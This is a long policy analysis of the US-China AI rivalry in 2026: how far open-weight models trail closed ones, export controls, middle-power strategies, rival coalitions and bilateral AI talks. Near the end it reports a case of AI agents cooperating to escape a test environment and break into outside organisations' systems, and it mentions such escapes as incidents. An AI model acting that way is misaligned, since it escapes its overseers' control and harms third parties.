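On 3 December 2026, the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

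The lag depends on the date and the test used to measure it. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model comes out. On the index that Willison cites, Kimi was slightly ahead of Fable 5.1 in October, while on Raschka's the two were level.

Open models are further behind in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found in October 2026 that the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested slightly older models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Even the longer lags are short by the standards of foreign policy, since a ministry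 can easily take six months to buy a computer system.

Raschka measured a three-month lag between open models and the frontier on 3 December 2026. *Prediction*, by Dborin, the founder of the AI company Doubleword, had extended the trend of a narrowing gap and named that same day as the date when an open model would reach the frontier.

### Why the real lag may be longer

Raschka measures the lag from the date the public can use a closed model, and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in April after testing, and a Chinese company publishes an equally good one in June, as soon as training ends. The measured lag would be two months, although the Chinese company finished its model five months later.

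American laboratories have stronger models than the ones they sell. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far more powerful than their public ones (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Parrack also mentions a model whose release OpenAI cancelled. If safety testing takes longer as models improve, the gap between public American and Chinese models could shrink while the real gap grows. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, which would lower estimates of the real gap.

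For example, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 as the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish without help, and gave it only to selected defenders. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that Z.ai's downloadable model had strong abilities of the same kind. The report comes from Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but Epoch AI's tests support it. Epoch AI's researchers had GLM-5.3 build working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. For most of those five months, a comparison limited to public models would have missed this ability.

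Public tests can also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* finds, across 17 benchmarks, a lag of four to six months where the test data are public and eight to ten months where they are private. Developers may train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which would inflate their models' scores. Three months is therefore probably the low end of a range that reaches ten or more, depending on the task and on what the leading laboratories have not released.

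### Who makes the open models

Open-weight models spread the ability to use AI much more than the ability to build it. A developer still has to pay for chips, data and engineers before deciding whether to release a model's weights, so the best open models come from the same places as the best closed ones.

*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a guest lecture at Harvard, lists 18 important open-weight releases from February 2023 to August 2026. Eleven are Chinese, five are American, and two are French. Both French models came from Mistral in 2023, and every later model on the list is from China or the United States.

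Developers outside the United States and China also build open models. A public consortium in Switzerland trained one on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code, according to Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026). In Mozilla's ranking for 1 September, though, the top four models were closed and the next four open. None of the 16 notable open releases the report examined included the full account of training data required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source. A Kenyan or Brazilian team can adapt such a model to its own language but cannot easily reproduce it.

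The supply of new models also depends on decisions in Beijing and Washington. Chinese laboratory leaders told the Asia Society that they felt no government pressure to stop publishing, even as press reports suggested that Beijing was considering export restrictions on its most advanced models. Mozilla notes that Washington considered but rejected a ban on open models in the summer of 2026. If both governments restricted open models, other countries would keep what they had already downloaded but would get few free updates.

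### Chips can be withheld, weights cannot be recalled

A September 2026 commentary in Caixin Global, a Chinese business news outlet, discusses at which layer of the AI stack a division between the two powers could hold. That depends on whether one actor can control the layer. A few companies make advanced chips, the fast memory they use and the machines that print them, so the United States and its partners can count shipments and stop them.

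Models are harder to restrict. Once a company has published its weights, thousands of people have copies, and a government would have to police every developer and business to stop their use. Distillation leaves almost no trace, so sanctions against it would be hard to enforce. The commentary therefore predicts an uneven split, in which hardware divides into two separate systems but software still crosses the border freely. It argues that this would be the worst of both worlds, because everyone would pay for duplicate infrastructure without getting the security that the split was supposed to bring.

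The contrast between the layers is real but less sharp than this, because some chips reach China despite export controls. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Even if smuggled AI chips explain the whole difference, they cost a small fraction of what Microsoft spent in a single year, so controls that leak this much can still keep a rival short of compute.

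Distillation also leaves some trace when the stronger model is closed, because the supplier sees every query. OpenAI has described the methods it believes its copiers use. Distilling an open model is much harder to detect, because the copier can do all the work on its own machines.

Model weights are of little use without chips to run them. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a single copy takes up 2.8 terabytes, roughly the memory of 20 Nvidia H200 chips. A country could download the model in a day and still lack the hardware to offer it to every hospital. Smaller models run on laptops and even phones, as Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* points out, but they are further from the frontier. Whoever controls the chips therefore keeps some control over how widely others can use the best open models, but cannot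 stop them from downloading the weights.

Model weights also become outdated. If the lag is a few months and AI keeps progressing at its present speed, a country that lost access to new releases would notice the effect fairly soon in cybersecurity and much later in document translation.

### The June 2026 cut-off

The US banned foreign use of Anthropic's two most advanced models on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw them, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare calls this a licensing system in practice, although the executive order behind the government's testing framework states that it creates no licensing requirement.

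The damage to customers depended on how they had built their systems. By one estimate, the best open model that month, GLM-5.2, was about 3.4 months behind the closed frontier, so a foreign company that could switch to it would have lost a few months of progress. A company that had designed its software around Anthropic's models would also have had to retest everything with a different model, with only 19 days to do it.

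The Caixin Global commentary cites the episode as evidence that cutting off access cannot keep AI capability within a country's borders, because it still spreads through open weights and distillation. That seems right about capability in general, but it is less reassuring about the frontier, since no open model at the time matched what Anthropic had withdrawn. The order also did nothing to help other countries build a substitute. It showed that one government can decide within days who may use the best models made on its territory, as the two-power argument would predict.

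### What experts expect by 2035

The CFR survey is the broadest attempt so far to find out whether specialists think the concentration will last. Brandt and Segal report that 46 percent of respondents expected two or three frontier actors in 2035, while 54 percent expected dozens.

They agreed far more about governance. Just over half scored its coherence below 30 out of 100, and the average was 32.

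The survey also asked what might change these expectations:

| Event | Expected effect |
|---|---|
| Government takeover of a frontier laboratory, or a serious accident | Over 60% expected more concentrated capability |
| Conflict between the United States and China | 53% expected more concentrated capability |
| Binding international treaty | 43% expected more concentrated capability; over 70% expected more coherent governance |
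| Major open-source frontier model, or shared compute in the Global South | Over 65% expected capability to spread |
| Large protests against AI | 54% expected little effect on capability; 44% expected more coherent governance |

Brandt and Segal suggest that, when answering about a treaty, the respondents had in mind something like Cold War arms control, which would limit how many actors can build frontier AI. A treaty that both concentrated capability and made governance more coherent would bring the joint version of the two-power scenario closer. Countries that want both a binding treaty and a wide spread of capability may therefore have to choose between them, or write the treaty very carefully.

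A survey like this can help show where informed people disagree and what would change their minds, but it cannot give the probability of either future. Capability does not have a 54 percent chance of spreading just because 54 percent of respondents expect it to, and averaging the answers of two opposed camps produces a view that neither holds. The respondents were also not a random sample, and they said they were very uncertain about a date nearly ten years away.

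Some of the disagreement may be about words, since Brandt and Segal note that respondents could have understood the spread of frontier AI in different ways. They could have counted all the countries that can run a near-frontier model, of which there are already dozens, or only the two that can train one. The open-model releases since the survey, including Kimi K3.1 Pro, have increased the number of countries that can run such a model but not the number that can train one.

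## Can other states avoid choosing a side?

Only American and Chinese companies can train a frontier model today, but that alone does not force every other government to accept whatever they offer. A country that depends on foreign AI can still refuse bad terms if it can switch suppliers, or if the supplier needs something from it in return. The premise about dependence fails if enough states can refuse in this way. But *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian foreign policy institute oiip, argues that no state besides the US and China can secure every layer of the AI stack, which leaves the others a choice between "different forms of managed dependency".

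### Pooling enough to refuse

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) makes the fullest case that middle powers can avoid choosing a side by acting together. It proposes "modular sovereignty", in which a group led by Europe, Japan and South Korea would share whatever needs scale, such as large training runs, data centres and testing, while each member would control what it built on top. Members would still buy American chips and use Chinese open models, but they would have alternatives at enough layers of the technology that no single supplier could halt all their AI work.

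The proposal focuses on AI in factories, power grids, railways and hospitals, where American platforms are less entrenched than in offices. China is already strong there and accounted for 54 percent of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024, so Brookings advises against competing on price. It recommends targeting markets where buyers care who controls the system. A water regulator, for example, may reject a Chinese controller no matter how cheap it is.

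Japan's Noetra project has investment from 44 companies and organisations and is building models for robots and industry. Rival manufacturers could train a shared model without letting raw data leave their plants. But Noetra's planned computing cluster will use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which exposes it to American export controls.

The plan relies more on public purchasing than on subsidies. EU public bodies buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year, while the EU's July 2026 tender for very large AI data centres offers at most €10 billion of public money. Only a small part of that €2 trillion could go to AI. Still, if governments committed a fixed share of their spending on rail or telecoms systems to one another's suppliers, those suppliers could borrow against the contracts. Launch orders of this kind helped Airbus grow. By contrast, Gaia-X, a European cloud project, had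 a standards association but little capital and no product, and it never produced a rival to the American companies.

Brookings acknowledges that the effort would need several hundred billion dollars, while existing European and national schemes could plausibly supply tens of billions. It also warns that Washington might respond with conditions on chip licences, tighter cloud contracts or pressure through its security alliances. Europe, Japan and South Korea make lithography machines, memory chips and materials that American companies need, but Brookings does not want them to use these as threats, because that would invite a confrontation. Mutual dependence can restrain Washington without any threat, but it does so less if Washington is confident that nobody will ever make one.

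Others favour similar coalitions. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, recommends small groups of trusted partners with complementary strengths, and Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) finds that middle powers increasingly recognise that they need to cooperate. All these proposals accept much of the two-power argument, since they accept that other states will depend on the US or China and try to keep that dependence from forcing them to obey.

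### Brokers between the two powers

A state might also gain influence because Washington and Beijing do not trust each other. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) starts from the problem that even someone with all of a large model's weights may be unable to say why it gave a particular answer, because its behaviour comes from billions of interacting parameters. Governments that want assurance about a model therefore have to rely on procedures such as tests, audits and certificates. Drug regulators can similarly approve a medicine on trial evidence without fully knowing how it works.

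Influence then moves towards whoever runs those procedures credibly. The United States and China cannot verify each other's capabilities or promises, and neither is likely to accept the other's auditors. Tran thinks a "technological swing state", with technical skill and good relations with both, could do the certifying. Tran describes three strategies, using South Korea, Singapore and India as cases. A state can delay commitments while it is unclear which technology or rules will prevail. It can align with one power in some fields only, or translate between rival systems of rules, for instance by designing a safety test that both powers accept.

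But a broker can work only with both sides' permission. The Korean armistice of 1953 set up a commission of Swedes, Swiss, Poles and Czechoslovaks to check that neither side was bringing in new weapons. The communist side obstructed its inspectors in the North, and in 1956 the American-led command ended their work in the South. AI inspectors would need far more intrusive access than inspectors checking ports for weapons, and China already objects to inspections that would expose confidential models. Brokerage looks more promising for shared test methods, which reveal little about any one model, than for checking compliance with a treaty. Even with test methods, a broker would have more influence over how the powers measure a danger than over how they respond to it.

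### Rules from many forums

In *Beyond the AI arms race*, Turobov (2026) argues that the search for a third pole overlooks governance that already exists. His team at Cambridge's Bennett School analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies, including the UN, NATO, the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). They found similar priorities across the documents, such as accountability for automated decisions, data protection and help for workers whose jobs change, although they had expected a split along geopolitical lines.

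Regional organisations pursue transparency in different ways. APEC, the forum of Pacific economies, emphasises requiring human officials to authorise a system before it is used. ASEAN emphasises telling citizens when AI affects a decision about them, and the African Union wants explanations that make sense locally. Turobov calls these approaches functionally equivalent because each lets people examine, contest and correct a decision. If governments recognised one another's methods on that basis, they could cooperate without writing identical laws.

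He also thinks hosting the discussion is a form of power. ASEAN has agreements on AI with the US, China and India but hasn't adopted anyone's model. The OECD's AI principles were a voluntary text in 2019, and by 2024 the G20 had endorsed them and national strategies referred to them.

This is good evidence that the two powers do not write all the rules, but weaker evidence that other states can hold them to any. A government can agree that AI should be accountable without committing to much, and the methods may be less equivalent than they look. If a bank's AI turns someone down for a loan, being told so helps them little unless an official has the authority to reverse the decision. The United States, China or both also belong to most of the bodies Turobov studied. When the US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's best models in June 2026, none of these bodies had a rule that could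 stop it.

### Four futures for a middle power

How much any of these strategies can achieve depends partly on how AI develops. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a Carnegie Endowment article, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) think the two most important variables are the speed of progress at the frontier and the frontier premium, which is the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives. Combining the two variables gives four scenarios.

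| | Small frontier premium | Large frontier premium |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow progress** | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
| **Fast progress** | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

In Chokepoint World, one company or a small group builds systems that rivals cannot copy. Laboratories learn to block distillation, export controls remain effective, and the gap between American and Chinese systems grows quickly. The US government then has the ability and a motive to ration access, and the Carnegie team expects it to sharply restrict public use of the strongest models. Allies might lobby for access for their government agencies. The best option for some middle powers is to own a part of the supply chain that makes the United States reluctant to cut them off.

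Priorities differ under the other three combinations of these two variables. If progress is slow and good models are cheap, the countries that use AI well will gain most, so governments should invest in skills, data and public service reform. If progress is fast and models are still cheap, nearly everyone, including criminals, gets powerful systems at about the same time. Governments would then have to strengthen cyber defences and help displaced workers within a few years. If progress is slow but the premium is large, suppliers can sort customers into tiers, but the slower pace gives other countries time to bargain for a better tier or build something together.

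Phillips-Robins and colleagues at Carnegie argue that supply-chain leverage helps middle powers in almost all of these futures, and helps most in the ones that threaten them most. If suppliers withhold the best models, a country that makes something scarce can use it to bargain for access. If good models are free, the country has less need of leverage but still earns money, because people need chips, memory and electricity to run the models. The team adds that such positions take a long time to build. Taiwan's came from investments it began in the early 1980s.

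Progress is fast today, but the premium depends on the task, so no single scenario fits. Open models trail by about three months on general tests and by six or seven in cybersecurity. A government may therefore already be in Transform or Die when it translates documents, but close to Chokepoint World when it defends a power grid.

A February 2026 Chatham House paper also includes specialising in one segment of the supply chain among its four routes for middle powers. But Dylan, in *Challenges to Chokepoints*, draws on interviews with former American and Dutch officials to question whether controlling a segment brings leverage. One reason for doubt is that withholding equipment can take years to have its full effect. A supplier of models can cut a customer off within hours, whereas a chip factory that stops receiving new lithography machines can keep producing for years on the ones it has.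 The government that withholds the machines also hurts its own exporter from the first day. A chokepoint may therefore be more useful for deterring a supplier from starting a dispute than for winning one.

### Doubts about the middle-power project

The columnist Gideon Rachman, in *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026), thinks smaller nations are "already dangerously dependent" and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. He wrote this in November, after the presidents of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen. If he is right, countries cannot bargain over AI separately from their other needs. South Korea makes much of the memory in advanced AI systems, but it also relies on American troops for its defence, and Washington can bring up those troops in talks about memory chips.

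According to Schwab and colleagues, Anton Leicht, who co-wrote *The AI Divide*, argues that the EU's AI Act has faltered, with repeated delays and politically fragile enforcement. He also argues that international agreements cannot bind a US government that treats control over domestic AI development as a strategic necessity. He adds that European rules once spread abroad partly because few politicians paid attention to them, but that time is over. He concludes that these states should govern how people use AI and give up trying to restrain its developers.

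Schwab and colleagues' survey of 20 jurisdictions gives him some support. Sixteen have provisions in at least three of four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22 percent of the provisions are in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU has a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models. Most of the bodies that test models have no power to act on what they find. The survey also shows that states could build on existing institutions. For example, a regulator that already receives reports of faulty medical devices could receive reports of faulty medical AI without waiting for a treaty.

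*The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) recommends that these states instead adapt frontier AI to their governments and economies, a race in which they could even lead. In the interview that Reed introduces in *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht wants allied democracies to build their own frontier models, at a cost of about $500 billion over four years. That is $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of what five American companies may spend on capital projects in 2026. Adopting existing models is enough while a country can get good ones from someone, but a joint laboratory would protect it if that access ended.

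By October he had moved closer to the industrial strategy that Brookings favours, although with American partners. He argued that Europe has industrial data and expertise but no frontier models, so it should combine its strengths with those of the American laboratories. Caffarra (2026) replies in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* that this would lead to further capture. Who is right depends on which side could leave the partnership more easily. A factory keeps some power over a laboratory that needs continuing access to data it cannot get elsewhere. But if the laboratory learns what it needs in two years, while the factory has redesigned its production around one model, power shifts to the laboratory.

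A two-power order could also come about through neglect, without governments deciding to join a bloc. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht describes governments that fail to secure chips, data centres or access to models because they underestimate AI. When demand becomes obvious, China offers to build the infrastructure quickly and they accept, which leaves them dependent on Chinese technology for the long term.

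### Signing up with Washington, Beijing or both

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of minerals, energy, chips and AI infrastructure. Zhao Minghao, a professor at Fudan University, lists its initial members as Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the Netherlands, Britain, Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Australia. By its second summit in June 2026 it had 24 signatories. Zhao says it aims to reduce reliance on rival countries for materials and parts, coordinate export controls and investment screening, and build a "trusted" technology system that runs from cables to AI models. The founding declaration is not legally binding. In March 2026 the US government added an investment fund with $250 million of its own money, and in November the partners signed a further declaration in San Francisco.

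A wider group of 35 signed the US AI Opportunity Statement in June 2026. On 16 July, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of WAICO, China's counterpart, in Shanghai. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. China had proposed the organisation a year earlier, but no country had formally announced it would join before the signing.

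Washington soon objected to countries that joined both. Reuters reported on 14 August that the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. According to Brookings, the draft describes Pax Silica as a commitment incompatible with membership in "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own." The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish whether it would be sent. By October the department was saying something similar in public, telling Chan and Tang that countries could not be trusted partners while "substantively engaging" in initiatives with a competing vision for superintelligence.

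A government could argue that attending WAICO meetings is not substantive engagement, so the warning's wording gives both sides room to avoid a break. The warning could also apply well beyond China. Brookings points out that the draft never names Beijing, and that "duplicative" might cover a joint project by Japan, South Korea and Europe. If Washington applied it that way, Pax Silica would hinder middle powers from building the independent capacity they need to bargain with either power.

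### Singapore

Singapore belongs to Pax Silica, but it hedges mainly through its companies and researchers. American cloud providers run data centres there, and TikTok, which China's ByteDance developed, has a headquarters in the city. The national AI programme built early versions of its model for Southeast Asian languages on American open models, then released a version based on Alibaba's Qwen in November 2025. Low (2025), in *How Middle Powers Can Navigate the AI Duopoly*, thinks middle powers should seek influence in the parts of the industry still open to them, and hosting companies from both sides is one of these.

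Singapore also comes closest to the broker that Tran describes. In 2025 it brought together researchers from American and Chinese institutions to agree on priorities for AI safety research. But the resulting list of research problems did not require any laboratory to admit inspectors.

The US and China can both exert influence in Singapore, even though it is a neutral hub. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers suspected of containing restricted Nvidia chips, while Washington was worried about smuggling through the region. Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders, moved to Singapore that year and agreed in December to sell itself to Meta. Despite the move, China's commerce ministry began examining within weeks whether the deal complied with Chinese export rules.

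Singapore does have a choice, but only while both powers find the arrangement useful. Hass (2025), in *US-China AI Competition*, advises Southeast Asian governments to accept the discomfort of being in the middle, because aligning with only one power would leave them with fewer options and in more danger. Singapore, a rich financial centre with trusted courts, can follow this advice more easily than a poorer neighbour that needs someone to finance its first large data centre.

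### Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan is the clearest case of formal membership in both camps. Its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, went to Washington in June 2026 to join Pax Silica and to Shanghai three weeks later to sign the WAICO agreement. Chan and Tang report that the country hopes to gain technology partnerships and manufacturing jobs from Pax Silica, and a voice in setting standards from WAICO.

Kazakhstan, which has critical minerals and cheap electricity, has so far attracted investment from both sides. This year it signed a deal worth up to $10 billion, involving Nvidia, for a "data center valley". Local officials put Chinese direct investment in 2025 at a record $2.8 billion. The American figure is a ceiling for a planned project, so it isn't directly comparable with the Chinese figure for one completed year. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Chan and Tang that countries like Kazakhstan have power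 because Beijing needs partners for its coalition. Washington already has a large network of allies, so it may have less reason to compete for these countries.

Kazakhstan's position is also weak. The former Kazakh diplomat Dana Masalimova says "everyone is hedging" but calls the country's situation very precarious. Its data centres would need American chips, which Washington can license or refuse, and it shares long borders with China and Russia, both members of WAICO. It has so far avoided choosing because neither power has penalised it for keeping ties with the other. This position is temporary and will become harder to maintain once the data centres are running, because billions of dollars of equipment will then depend on one supplier for replacements.

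### The European Union

The EU has far more leverage than Singapore or Kazakhstan but has still joined the American coalition. France opposed membership at first, and EU ambassadors did not authorise the European Commission to sign until late June 2026. The Commission presented membership as compatible with its plans for technological sovereignty. Yurieva expects a "managed duality", in which the EU stays in Pax Silica while building its own infrastructure and enforcing its own rules.

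Europe's strongest leverage in the supply chain is the Dutch company ASML. But ASML's most advanced lithography machines contain American technology, including a light source from San Diego, and US export rules cover some foreign equipment that contains such technology. Under American pressure, the Netherlands has never allowed ASML to ship these machines to China. So far, Europe's leverage has therefore served American policy. It could still make the US government hesitate to cut Europe off from frontier models, but nobody has tested this.

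The EU has a more independent kind of power through law, because its AI Act applies to American and Chinese developers without either government's agreement. Since 2 August 2026, the Act has allowed the Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale in Europe and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

It is uncertain whether the EU's rules change the models themselves. Schwab and colleagues discuss two opposing arguments. The first is that the rules might not spread the way Europe's data-protection law did. Companies rebuilt their systems to meet that law and then had little reason to keep a weaker version for other markets, but an AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and give the full risk documents only to Europeans. The second is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose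 AI apply to the model itself. Making a separate model for each market would be expensive, so a developer who signs the code may end up following it everywhere. This second argument is stronger for safety training than for paperwork.

The EU can also block a model more easily than it can obtain one. In 2024, Meta withheld from the EU a model that could process images, citing uncertainty about EU rules. European investment helps to build the American lead in AI. Yurieva reports that private investment funds based in the EU put $6.8 billion into EU AI companies in 2025 and $6.21 billion into American ones. The EU therefore relies on others to supply AI but sets its own rules, a combination that the two-power argument does not allow for. It could lose that independence if it had to weaken enforcement to get access to models.

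### What the end of hedging would look like

Signatures on declarations are poor evidence of whether a state has chosen a side. A government can sign two declarations and still buy everything from one side, or sign neither and mix suppliers. A change of supplier also proves little if the government switched because the new one was cheaper.

A refusal by Washington or Beijing would be better evidence. If Washington denied Kazakhstan a chip licence and gave WAICO membership as the reason, or if Beijing withheld minerals or loans from a country because it belonged to Pax Silica, joining both would carry a penalty. One such case might be a bargaining move. If several governments then left one of the two bodies, or stayed as members but stopped taking part, states of that size would no longer be free to belong to both.

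A state's loss of the ability to hedge between the two blocs may show up in contracts before it shows up in diplomacy. A hospital system can still hedge if it can move its records and software to another model within a few months, but not if its supplier forbids equipment from the other bloc, or if American and Chinese systems become so incompatible that switching means replacing the data centre. Governments can test their position by asking ministries what they would do if their main supplier cut them off tomorrow, and then requiring them to rehearse it.

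The EU would be tested if the Commission found an American model in breach of the AI Act and Washington threatened to limit access to chips or models in response. If the Commission then dropped the case, it would show that Europe's legal power depends on its suppliers. Kazakhstan may be tested sooner. If the Nvidia chips for its data centre valley arrive on schedule while its officials remain active in Shanghai, it would show that the State Department's warning was negotiable.

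## Can Washington and Beijing agree on rules for everyone?

Kazakhstan and the European Union can still bargain with Washington and Beijing because the two powers want different things. They would lose much of that freedom if the two powers agreed on AI rules and pressed everyone else to follow them, as the joint version of the two-power order predicts. So far the two governments have agreed to talk, to warn each other about accidents and to keep humans in charge of some military decisions, none of which obliges companies or third countries to do anything.

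### The official talks

| Meeting | What came of it | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | First government talks on AI | No joint statement |
| Lima, November 2024 | Agreement that humans keep control over the use of nuclear weapons | How either side could check |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Agreement to hold government talks on AI | The details, which took until September |
| New York, September 2026 | First AI talks under Trump; US proposal for an alert system | Chip controls, which were off the agenda |
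| Washington, September 2026 | A regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | What counts as an incident |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | By the American account, an understanding on humans in military decisions | What it covers and how it would work |

*How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (Sun, 2026) reports that the delegations in Geneva discussed AI's risks and ways to govern it globally. The Americans also complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions. The Biden administration left office without a second round of talks. Contact resumed under Trump. After he met Xi in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, both governments said they would continue to cooperate on AI, and the two leaders agreed on formal talks the following May.

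Those talks took place in September as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The US wanted the two governments to tell each other about AI incidents that threaten national security, Sedensky (2026) reported in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, told reporters that export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were not on the agenda, according to the Chinese news outlet Caixin.

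Holding AI talks in a trade forum gives them senior sponsors but also exposes them to trade disputes, and the current tariff truce runs only until 10 January 2027. China has cut off talks in response to unrelated disputes before. In August 2022, it suspended climate talks and called off several military meetings after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan.

Days after the New York talks, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two leaders set up a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue and says both leaders accepted Trump's preferred term. But the official Chinese list of results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), calls it the "AI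 Dialogue". The list also includes a plan for the two militaries to finish a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthrough in the summit, though analysts valued the working groups it created.

The November meeting in Shenzhen lasted about an hour. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented the resulting agreement on AI as a major achievement but described its terms in two different ways, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved. A drone that picked out and hit a single truck on its own might break the first rule but not the second.

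The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi as saying that AI must always remain under human control, but does not mention military uses of AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. The presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

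### What the unofficial talks have prepared

Scholars from the two countries have been meeting about AI for much longer than their governments have. Since October 2019, Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of talks on AI and international security. Diplomats call such talks track two. The participants are scholars, retired officials and former officers, who can speak more freely because they cannot commit their governments. The two institutions have published an interim report and three reports each on the meaning of AI terms, according to the centre's June 2026 collection *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* ("AI development, application and governance in China and the United States").

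Agreeing on vocabulary is more useful than it sounds. A promise to report every serious "incident" achieves little if one government counts any escape from a test environment and the other counts only attacks that cause damage. The September agreement leaves room for this difference.

Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, argues in the collection that governments will increasingly mistake malfunctions for hostile acts. As AI systems become more autonomous and harder to interpret, a government that finds one inside its networks may be unable to tell an accident from an attack. She proposes more expert talks on frontier risks, better communication about major incidents, joint discussion of safety tests, and confidence-building measures for military AI.

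Qi Haotian, whose theory of risk and cooperation appeared earlier, has the most practical plan for an incident channel. It should establish whether a dangerous anomaly is real, how far it extends and whether it is still spreading, and leave questions of blame for later. The two sides would exchange a short standard form as soon as something happened, stating:

- when it happened and which sectors it affected;
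- how confident the sender is about the cause;
- any signs that someone has disguised the source;
- what the sender has done to contain it.

Dong Ting, also at the Tsinghua centre, applies the same idea to faked videos and documents. During the Cuban missile crisis, one important message from Khrushchev took nearly 12 hours to decode, and the hotline set up in 1963 was meant to give leaders time to check before they reacted. Someone can now make a convincing fake in minutes, but forensic examination can take weeks. Dong wants the two governments to give each other a few hours to check suspicious material before responding. She also wants each country's labels for AI-generated content to be readable in the other.

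A channel between the two governments helps only if both sides answer it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An AI incident would probably need a reply within hours, so technical staff on both sides would need permission to exchange the form without waiting for their leaders.

Sun Chenghao wants to extend the Lima agreement on nuclear weapons. Washington and Beijing could ask Britain, France and Russia to adopt it, take it to the United Nations, and later apply it to powerful conventional weapons. They could also make it more precise by dividing the path to a nuclear launch into steps and assessing the risk of using AI at each one. He thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. Britain and France made a similar promise alongside the United States in 2022,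 so Russia's agreement would be the main gain. The step-by-step assessment would help more than adding another country, because a human can formally order a launch while relying entirely on an AI system's warning.

In *Promising Topics for US-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for common ground in more than 40 government and company documents, which they read in the original languages. They sorted the contents with an adapted version of AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, and compared which risks and remedies each country's documents mentioned. They found moderate or strong overlap on several topics, including algorithmic transparency, system reliability and the need to consult many groups.

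This method can suggest topics for negotiation, but it cannot show what either government would give up. The two countries may also use the same word for different practices. In China, transparency can mean registering an algorithm with the state, while in the United States it more often means giving users or the public information about a system. The study also predates Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which changed American priorities. And the topics with the most overlap are easier to agree on because they offer less military advantage than cyberattacks or autonomous weapons.

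### Cooperation without trust

Singer, who co-directs the Carnegie Endowment's work on Chinese AI, wants to begin with small agreements to prevent extreme risks, manage crises and develop ways to check that promises are kept. He argues that each side can gain from a small agreement even if it distrusts the other, and that working together on one makes the next easier. He disagrees both with Americans who want a full treaty now and with those who think talks will achieve nothing unless China is desperate.

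His main example is an accident at OpenAI, in which AI agents worked together to break out of a test environment and entered the internal systems of outside organisations. Even if the two governments didn't trust each other's intentions, Beijing would want a quick explanation from Washington if the next victim were a Chinese company, and Washington would want one from Beijing if a Chinese model did the same to an American company.

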